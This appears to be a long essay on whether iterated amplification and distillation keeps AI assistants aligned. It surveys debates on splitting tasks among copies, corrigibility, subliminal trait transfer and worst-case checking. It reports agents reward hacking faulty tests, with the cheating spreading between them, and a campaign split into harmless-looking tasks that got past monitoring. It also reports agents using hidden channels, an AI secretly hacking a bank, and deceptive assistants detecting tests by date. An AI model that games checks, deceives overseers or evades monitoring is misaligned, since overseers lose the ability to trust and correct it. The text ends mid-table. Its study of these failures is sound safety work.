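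Yudkowsky's workers are short of knowledge as well as time, but Zhu's first assistant already knows calculus and wouldn't need to rediscover it in a day. Yudkowsky's example is therefore less of a problem for Zhu when the group needs ideas that people have already written down. It is just as much of a problem when the group needs a new idea that takes longer than one shift to understand.

### The notes between shifts

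The same disagreement came up again in 2025. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* discusses handing safety research over to AI systems, such as simulated copies of Yudkowsky, which would later hand over to their own successors. In the discussion that followed, the post's author suggested that a simulation trusted to work for three months could start many others like it, and that together they might produce what one would produce in six months.

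A commenter replied that this was "blatantly not viable-in-general". If the copies work at the same time, they can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, unless there are exponentially many of them. If they work one after another, each can pass only a small amount of information to the next. The copies could get around these limits by each doing something trivial, such as imitating one logic gate in a circuit, but then the safety of each copy would be little evidence of the safety of the whole.

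The post's author conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient. The author meant it only to illustrate how safety might survive several handovers, and expected AI systems to find better methods.

The channel matters more when one worker has more to tell the next. In the rotation puzzle, each copy only has to pass on an orientation, which takes about 6 bits. Someone halfway through a research problem may have a dozen half-formed ideas and a feeling about which is worth pursuing, and much of that won't make it into the notes.

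Programmers have tried a game based on Christiano's idea, in which each player works on a hard programming puzzle for ten minutes and leaves notes for the next player. A typical puzzle is to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The game's inventor didn't expect to get far on it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours, the length of 30 turns.

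One player later recalled that some turns began with a ten-page document listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. At 250 words a minute, 5,000 words of notes would take 20 minutes to read, twice as long as a turn. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full puzzle.

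In factories, people split some kinds of work extremely well. Critics of Christiano's approach point out that it needs much more, because every subproblem must also split, and one that doesn't can hold up the whole answer. Real organisations often struggle to divide difficult work. Christiano's defenders reply that employees have conflicting interests and cost money, while copies of one assistant would share a goal and be cheap. The critics answer that even companies of about 20 people with a common aim have coordination problems, since it takes work to find out how much a request will burden somebody else.

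### Keeping every question simple

Christiano also has a safety reason for splitting questions into small pieces. A message might contain an argument so clever, or so disturbing, that it turns a cooperative person against the group. He calls such a message an *attack*. Adding copies of that person doesn't help, because they will all react to the argument the same way. *Security amplification* means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

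Christiano hopes that an attack has to be fairly complicated. If so, the group can break every complicated question into pieces too simple to contain an attack and show each member only one piece, so that no member reads anything dangerous.

To make this precise, he needs a measure of complexity. He imagines asking someone to make up a question at random, using any strategy that isn't deliberately harmful. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with question Q, its complexity is

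k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question with a one in a million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits, using base-2 logarithms. Let k⁰ be the complexity of the simplest questions, which the group can't break down any further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The plan can work only if k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ.

It also needs subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano builds this into µ by supposing that, half of the time, the person makes up a question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would come up in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ could come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

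µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) ÷ 2N.

The subquestion "When did this event happen?" could come from asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose a subquestion has 1,000 possible parents, each with a probability of one in a billion, and N is 16. The parents' probabilities add up to one in a million. Dividing by 32 gives the subquestion a probability of about 31 in a billion, so it is about 31 times as likely as any one parent and about 5 bits simpler. With only ten possible parents, the formula would not guarantee that the subquestion was simpler.

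In general, someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Since 32 is 2⁵, each of the 16 subquestions must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, and the protection comes from keeping that information from the group's members.

Christiano thought people could test whether the simplest questions were safe. Someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need about 50 years to produce 100 million (10⁸). But the testers could generate many questions at once, and Christiano suspected that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where between these the danger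 began.

He was much less confident about the theory. He wrote that his definition of complexity could not be right and hoped someone would find a better one. The safety estimates also rest on his intuition about how easily a careful, well-briefed person could be corrupted.

### What the fragments leave out

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders names two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work tend to confuse. A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can look at as much of it as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer can respond only to inputs from a limited set that people have checked for attacks. If an input is too large, the overseer passes its parts to other copies of itself without reading them.

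Saunders worked out how little a low-bandwidth overseer would see.

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale picture with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A low-bandwidth overseer has so few possible inputs that developers could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table. Saunders suggests this as a test. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could do a task should also doubt that the overseer could.

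Splitting a task into small pieces can make some knowledge unusable. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence without being able to fully explain how, but only if they see the whole sentence. If each member of a group sees just a word or two, nobody can use that knowledge, and the translation gets worse. Christiano concedes that after enough amplification the system may not know French at all, and may have to suggest looking the words up in a dictionary.

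Christiano would accept this loss. An assistant that can't translate could still learn to use outside sources, including human translators, and build up knowledge from them. His concern is whether the impoverished overseer is still universal. If it is, enough copies could learn to do whatever the overseer had lost.

Wei Dai, who came up with the translation example, argues that the loss extends far beyond translating French. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai suggests that people understand requests and try to be helpful much as they translate. They draw on a sense of what the other person probably means, what that person cares about and when to check, and they can't put most of it into words. An overseer who sees only fragments of a request can't use this sense either. Dai expects such an overseer to read requests too literally and often miss that a sentence has two meanings.

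Consulting outside sources doesn't obviously help. Long conversations with an outside person may expose that person to an attack, and the system would then learn from someone who has been corrupted. Short exchanges lose the same tacit knowledge as before.

In the discussion, Dai describes an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack *because* it expected the user to correct it. He hopes to find a small core of reasoning that avoids incorrigible behaviour from the start and gets better at understanding people as it is amplified. He agrees that a small core can't reliably detect ambiguity.

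This answers only part of Dai's objection, since a user is still in trouble if the assistant robs a bank by mistake. Christiano replies that an assistant could avoid such a simple mistake, and that it could admit ignorance or hand a question to someone else. Dai points out that the assistant would first have to recognise that a question was beyond its ability, and this skill may also be lost when the work is split into fragments. Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. Dai later added a note that the post uses "corrigibility" differently from Christiano.

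Saunders suggests that a community of AI researchers could spend years working out how to spot ambiguity, then train overseers to apply the results in small steps, so that overseers don't have to rely on what they could notice in 15 minutes. Dai finds it hard to imagine training like this that doesn't amount to giving people an algorithm to follow. They would then be "human transistors", and the developers could run the algorithm on a computer instead. Christiano answers that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, in which case amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation. He also thinks that even a person who sees only small inputs can express much more than hand-written code can. If IDA works at all, he gives about even odds that it will use an explicit core that people understand.

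Christiano has some informal evidence that small pieces can be enough for tasks that seem to need a view of the whole. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that the edges of an ear meet at 60 degrees. If the debaters still disagree about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily, and takes this as a strong sign that an amplified system could recognise pictures.

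Three rounds of a game provide little evidence. The debaters also see the whole picture, so they know to mention the ears. A group whose members each see at most 24 pixels would have to find the ears first, perhaps by checking very many possible shapes.

Saunders points out that it is easy to mistake Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth version for support for the high-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth version sounds more plausible, because capable people look at whole problems and use their common sense. But one corrupted copy could spread an attack to the rest, and Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version the most likely to solve this problem. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after realizing that the evidence was about two different proposals.

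### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The commenter who described the bottleneck between copies also wrote that Ought had tried roughly this years earlier and that it "did not work at all". One of Ought's trials, which involved no AI, had a more mixed result. It tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true (Ought, 2020).

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive view of gender. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be true given the evidence shown. The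 group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. The table shows results for claims alone, claims with quotations, and full arguments with an extra layer of smaller claims. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the group accepted.

| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
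|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the full arguments, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This is useful if the main aim is to avoid accepting false claims, although a group that rejected everything would judge about half of the claims correctly.

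The figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and chose them separately for each row. Three other sets of rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought couldn't tell whether the extra layer of claims made a real difference, which is the main thing a test of splitting should establish.

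Under one set of rules, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations the judges saw, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from details such as one character's college degree, but no short quotation made it clear.

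True claims failed for a similar reason. One review spent a whole paragraph describing a decent woman's bad luck in a way that made clear the reviewer liked the film, though no single sentence stated this. This is Dai's concern on a small scale, since the readers had to deal with only about 5,000 characters of ordinary English.

Ought expected bigger trees to help, since they would leave room for more context, and hoped that trees with five layers could eventually handle whole collections of books. But an argument fails if any of its steps fails. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a sound argument passes 66% of the time with four steps and about once in 200 attempts with 50. The judges would therefore have to become much more reliable as the trees grew.

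## Does good behaviour survive repeated amplification and training?

In each round of IDA, good behaviour has to survive two changes. Amplification joins trustworthy assistants into a group that may not be trustworthy, since the group could split every question successfully and still work towards something nobody wanted. Distillation then trains a new model, which may differ from the group in ways the overseer can't see.

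### How a well-meaning group can misbehave

Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. Some of the assistants suggest increasing the number of views. Others, given only that subgoal, meet it by counting every view three times. None of them is trying to cheat the operator, but the assistants that inflate the count haven't been told what the views are for, and those that suggested the subgoal never see how it was met.

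Yudkowsky thinks this is a general problem. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he recalls asking Christiano what a large group of small assistants would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, and none of them has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

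The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that if the room can understand Chinese when the person inside doesn't, it can also order a meal that the person would hate. Letting the workers in the bureaucracy break the rules when something seems wrong wouldn't help much, because they couldn't tell whether their calculation served a good purpose.

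Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a hacking group has already exploited this weakness. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other copies of Claude. The copies carried them out, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop them. In IDA, a well-meaning overseer would choose the subquestions instead of an attacker, so a similar failure would have to come from a mistake or from an assistant that had already gone wrong.

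Christiano replies that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures and "isn't a thing that magically happens". In Zhu's example, the trouble starts when somebody searches for anything that raises the view count. Christiano wants to begin with weak assistants that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. This tells developers what to avoid, but not how to avoid it. A useful group of assistants has to search for good plans, and searching for plans that do well on a subgoal is what caused the trouble in Zhu's example.

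Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that a group can be incorrigible even if each member is corrigible alone. They define "corrigible" narrowly: a corrigible agent would rather wait for human approval than act at once or switch itself off. In their main example, two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables.

| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
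|---|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| First system waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The numbers measure how well the first system does, and the second faces the same choice. When the other system is off, each does better by waiting (5) than by acting (4), so each is corrigible alone. If each expects the other to act, each does better by acting too (3) than by waiting (2), although both would prefer that everyone waited. Their behaviour changes because they expect something different of each other, while their goals stay the same.

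Copies of one assistant don't work for rival countries, so this example probably overstates the danger for IDA. Agrawal and colleagues also analyse agents that share a payoff but have different beliefs about what it will be. Such a group stays corrigible under only some kinds of belief. Copies start with the same beliefs, but they may draw different conclusions from the fragments they read.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

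Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how current models behave in groups by running 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

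Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. In some experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
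| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer's result is the most worrying for an overseer. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, so catching a bad answer doesn't protect the group if other copies can still read it.

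Teams could also start cheating without an example. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. Warnings were far less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after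 a warning if the cheat had an "accepted" label, compared with 20% if it had no label.

These experiments don't show that every model would behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one set-up may not do so in another.

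The habit of cheating also faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. After a handover, the rates were 39% and 32%. This favours weak HCH over strong HCH, whose shared memory makes it more like Vaid's teams.

IDA could also spread cheating, because the answers an overseer accepts become training data for the next assistant. Vaid didn't test this, and calls it an open question whether training on a cheat the overseer accepted would cause lasting misalignment.

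Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a test, and left each other messages through hidden channels. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals. Anderson also thinks agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed them.

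### Making a group more reliable

Even if cheating doesn't spread, occasional failures add up as a group grows. If an answer depends on ten copies, each of which goes wrong 1% of the time, about 10% of answers will contain an error. If ten such answers feed into a larger one, the chance that it contains an error rises to 63%.

In 2016 Christiano proposed countering this with *reliability amplification*, which uses several copies to make decisions more reliably than any one copy would. The simplest method is a majority vote, for example among copies that are each right 80% of the time.

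| Number of copies voting | Errors are independent | Half of the errors are shared by all copies | All errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% | 80% |

If each copy is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Shared errors limit how much voting can help, and copies of one model are likely to share many. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that copies usually get wrong. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time. Security amplification is supposed to deal with questions that corrupt nearly every copy.

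Voting also works only if the copies agree on the right answer, which is difficult for a question like how to run a city. Christiano therefore has three copies discuss the question. Each proposes an action and says which proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from the proposals with the most approval.

If each of the three copies has a 1% chance of being corrupt, at least two are corrupt only about 0.03% of the time, but exactly one is corrupt about 3% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random when one copy is corrupt would leave the failure rate at about 1%, the same as for a single copy. The method helps only if the two good copies can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance.

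Christiano lists several ways this could fail:

- The good copies might be unable to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting may never get the failure rate below 1%.
- A corrupt copy that is much cleverer than the others could win the argument.
- Long plans are harder than single decisions, because a copy may take a first step that makes sense only if that same copy stays in charge. The group would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.
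- Time spent arguing leaves less time for the question.

Vaid's results suggest what might happen when copies read each other's proposals. With one cheater among six teammates and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A discussion can therefore spread an error or correct it, depending on whether someone points out the problem before the group accepts the answer.

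Christiano expected reliability amplification to reduce capability somewhat and capability amplification to reduce reliability somewhat, but he hoped that alternating them would improve both. He thought this plausible but not certain. He wrote that if it fails, cascading errors could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned system out of weak aligned ones.

### Losses that add up, or repair themselves

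Distillation raises a similar worry about small losses. If each new assistant keeps 99% of its predecessor's good behaviour, and nothing repairs the rest, the share left after 100 rounds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Keeping 99.9% of good behaviour in each round would leave about 90% after 100 rounds. Good behaviour may not decline this smoothly, but even a very accurate copying process could go badly wrong over many rounds.

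Repair can keep losses from accumulating indefinitely. If each round lost 1% of the remaining good behaviour, then restored a tenth of everything missing so far, the share of good behaviour would settle at about 92%.

Christiano expects corrigibility to provide this kind of repair. Zhu concedes that if overseers delegate to assistants, which delegate to further assistants, the hundredth will probably have a badly distorted idea of what people want. Zhu therefore argues that the process has to pass on "alignment + extreme caution about whether it's aligned and cautious enough". An assistant with this caution asks when it is unsure, and the answers correct its mistakes. It also tries to learn about more ways things could go wrong, which makes it more cautious still. People call this a *broad basin of attraction*, because an assistant that starts anywhere near corrigibility is supposed to move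 towards it.

Formal models give this picture limited support. One such model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), describes an assistant that wants whatever its human wants but has to learn what that is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions that make such an assistant corrigible: that it interacts with the human only once, that the human is rational, and that human feedback has no downside. Small changes to these assumptions can make it incorrigible.

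A result from Agrawal and colleagues helps to explain why. In their model of a single agent with normally distributed beliefs, the agent waits for approval only if

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β.

Here μ is how much good the agent expects its action to do, σ² is its uncertainty about this, and β measures how error-prone it thinks the human is. With μ = 1 and β = 0.25, the agent defers as long as σ² is at least 0.5. If it learns more and σ² falls to 0.2, it stops deferring. Deference that depends on uncertainty can therefore disappear as an assistant becomes more knowledgeable. Amplification could partly offset this, because an overseer with better help makes fewer mistakes, which lowers β. Christiano also hopes for an assistant that *wants* to keep its overseer in control, but these models don't represent that desire.

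Yudkowsky agrees that corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, but he thinks training on examples labelled by people is very unlikely to find it. He thinks deferring to people with very different minds is unnatural for a capable reasoner, and he compares building an AI that does so to building a superintelligence that believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. Such a superintelligence is possible, but it would have to keep its false belief separate from everything else it knew about arithmetic, and every improvement in its reasoning would make that harder. Deference trained into a weak assistant could similarly break down in a stronger one.

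Christiano answers that he wants to train each new assistant to behave corrigibly on *all* inputs, rather than rely on corrigibility learned in one situation carrying over to a new one. He asks how much larger the model would have to be to do this in addition to its ordinary work.

A commenter on Zhu's FAQ suspected that the broad basin leads to "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn" rather than to true corrigibility. A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has only pretended to cooperate stops pretending. The commenter imagined an assistant that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving well and a hidden 1% on checking whether it is still in training. The overseer would reward it in every round, because it would give the same answers as a truly corrigible assistant.

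Christiano doesn't think such an assistant is in the basin. He thinks his argument rules out a gradual slide into bad behaviour, but not a sudden one. Developers would need other techniques to prevent a sudden change.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter an agent's goal so that the agent accepts corrections and creates only agents that also do both. The analysis assumes that developers know which actions create incorrigible successors. That assumption is hard to meet in IDA, because people can't fully inspect the successor that training produces.

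*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent will violate a safety rule, even if the agent learned the rules imperfectly and creates further agents. It also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no procedure can determine in every case whether the agent will ever become incorrigible. Developers can still certify its behaviour over a limited period.

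### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

An assistant might pick up a bad trait from training data that looks harmless. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. The resulting data did not explicitly mention cats, but a student model trained on it sometimes said that its favourite animal was the cat. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

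Cloud and colleagues tested misalignment as well as harmless traits like favourite animals. They used numbers, computer code and chains of thought. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiments on open models, and its results supported the original claims. The strength of the effect varied with the trait and the task, and one model showed almost no effect.

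Cloud and colleagues partly explained this by proving that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both began as the same model. They found no transfer between models that started out differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure to transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. In six tests with cats, dogs and tigers, the student's preference for the animal rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

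Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They compared many students trained on numbers from biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased ones. The table gives their results for small open models called Pythia.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
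|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect even crossed from one family of models to another in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained all of a model's parameters in the ordinary way, so the effect can't be due only to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Their result also partly answers the doubt raised by the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

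In other experiments, the student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each possible next word. This spread preferences more consistently and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal, the effect dropped sharply but didn't disappear if teacher and student were the same model.

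In IDA, the teacher and student would often be closely related models. In the 2018 experiment, X learned continuously from a system made of copies of itself. Even if an overseer approved every answer in the training data, the data could still pass on a trait that no answer revealed. Starting each assistant from an unrelated model would reduce this risk but would also give up whatever the previous assistant had learned about behaving well.

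The same mechanism might pass on corrigibility, since the mathematical argument applies to good and bad traits alike. But developers couldn't rely on it to copy a trait exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up preferences similar to the teacher's, and that a similar preference often grows more in the student than the teacher's own preference does.

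### The argument by induction

To argue that good behaviour lasts for any number of rounds, Christiano uses mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. He wants every assistant to have two properties:

- *A performance guarantee.* The assistant does well on average on the tasks it receives.
- *A control guarantee.* There is no input on which the assistant tries to work against its overseer.

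Developers first have to show that the initial assistant has both properties. They then have to show that if an assistant A has both, so does the amplified system Amplify(A), and that if Amplify(A) has both, so does the new assistant, Distill(Amplify(A)). If all of this holds, every later assistant has both properties.

Good average performance isn't enough for control, because a single treacherous answer could disable the overseer. Demanding perfect performance on every input would be hopeless, but Christiano hopes that control is easier to achieve, since it allows ordinary mistakes.

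A commenter on Zhu's FAQ found a gap in the last step. Distillation might introduce a harmful tendency, which Amplify(A) would have to notice. The control guarantee is only that Amplify(A) won't misbehave itself, and the performance guarantee allows it to miss obscure cases. The commenter concluded that the argument needs a third guarantee, that each amplified system can detect violations in its successor.

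Christiano replied that detecting bad behaviour is another task, so the performance guarantee can cover it. Developers would repeatedly ask Amplify(A) to find an input on which the new assistant would behave badly. A 10% failure rate at this task would mean that 10% of the tests miss a problem, not that the new assistant misbehaves on 10% of inputs. The chance that five independent tests all miss a problem would be 1 in 100,000.

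The commenter then imagined an Amplify(A) that inspects almost every possible assistant well but fails on the one developers train. Its average performance would still look excellent. Christiano answered that the average should cover only the assistant currently being trained. He would devote about half of Amplify(A)'s tasks to checking that assistant, so that a failure there would sharply lower the average.

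This removes the counterexample but leaves a more basic difficulty. The tests are independent only if Amplify(A) fails by chance. If it lacks a concept needed to recognise the problem, it will miss the problem all five times, and nobody will know that its average is poor. The commenter asked how developers could tell whether any model they could train could do the checking. Christiano had already accepted that "we are just screwed anyway" if Amplify(A) can't do it.

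Christiano compared a successful method to a good cryptography library, which takes a lot of work to get right but then lets people keep up with faster computers by choosing longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of problem at more than a third, and understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it isn't.

### Checking for the worst case

The control guarantee requires a way to rule out rare disasters. In February 2018, Christiano described three approaches, which he hoped would work better together.

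*Adversarial training* uses a second model to search for inputs that make the assistant misbehave, then trains the assistant on them. The search may never find every such input. Christiano imagines that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and finding ten more would take about 1,000 years.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops Christiano's suggestion that the search could describe dangerous situations instead of constructing them. It also estimates how much ordinary testing can show. Suppose an assistant gives *m* good answers in tests and will give *n* more answers in use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one bad answer in use is

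*n* ÷ (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million good answers in tests, the risk of at least one bad answer is about 1% over the next 10,000 answers and about 50% over the next million. These estimates assume that the assistant can't tell tests from real use. A deceptive assistant might do so by checking the date, since any date later than its training data suggests that training is over.

The post also describes a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think. This is a serious possibility for Zhu's restricted assistant, which might pass every test because it never has time to consider deceiving anyone. Amplification would then give it that time. The overseer would have to check how the assistant would behave with more time as well as under the limit.

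One safeguard in the post is to keep earlier versions of the model. If an overseer discovers a problem, it can search those versions to find where the problem began, then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the overseer notices the problem before the model becomes able to fool the overseer.

*Verification* looks for a mathematical proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is hard because large models are very complicated and nobody has a precise definition of "bad behaviour" to use in the proof. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. He thinks the first round might be easier to verify, because developers could restrict the questions to a small range or use a weak model. Zhu's limits could therefore also make it possible to prove something about the first assistant.

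*Transparency* means looking inside the model. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and test only whether they solve them. The humans always do, so the aliens consider them reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. Christiano warns against just training away whatever such an inspection finds, because that could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He would instead treat a discovery as a near miss and rethink the project.

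Some of this work continues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. One of its researchers describes a plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from a model's internal workings, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Developers wouldn't need to have seen an example of the failure. The method cannot assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, so good results on 100 random inputs don't count as evidence about how the model handles other inputs.

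The researcher also describes the Chinese Room Bureaucracy problem at the scale of a single model. One artificial neuron can't be deceptive, so examining neurons one at a time would find no deception in any model. Deception depends on how the parts interact, so ARC wants to break a model into simple pieces that can't combine to produce it.

ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm works on average over networks with random parameters, but trained models have structure that random ones lack, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to account for that structure. Its researchers have spent very little time on real-world data, and recently very little on what a model should be aligned *to*. They also hope to detect when a model gives a good-looking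 answer for the wrong reasons. This would address deception directly, but one ARC researcher can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

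## Can people with AI help supervise a model stronger than themselves?

Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its internal workings, so its overseer mostly has to judge what it writes. Zhu's plan depends on the amplified overseer doing this well enough to stay ahead of each new assistant. Researchers have tested parts of this premise since 2022, usually with one chatbot instead of the team of assistants, and sometimes with a small AI model instead of the person.

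### People with an unreliable chatbot

If a model were better than every human expert, nobody could tell whether its overseer had judged it correctly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called *sandwiching*. Experimenters choose a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark those answers.

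The answer key makes such an experiment possible, but it also limits the experiment to mistakes that the participants missed and somebody else could catch. Later experiments on oversight by people or AI models have also used questions with known answers or games with a declared winner, so none of them directly measures harm that nobody can recognise.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version of sandwiching with a chatbot built by Anthropic. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

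| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
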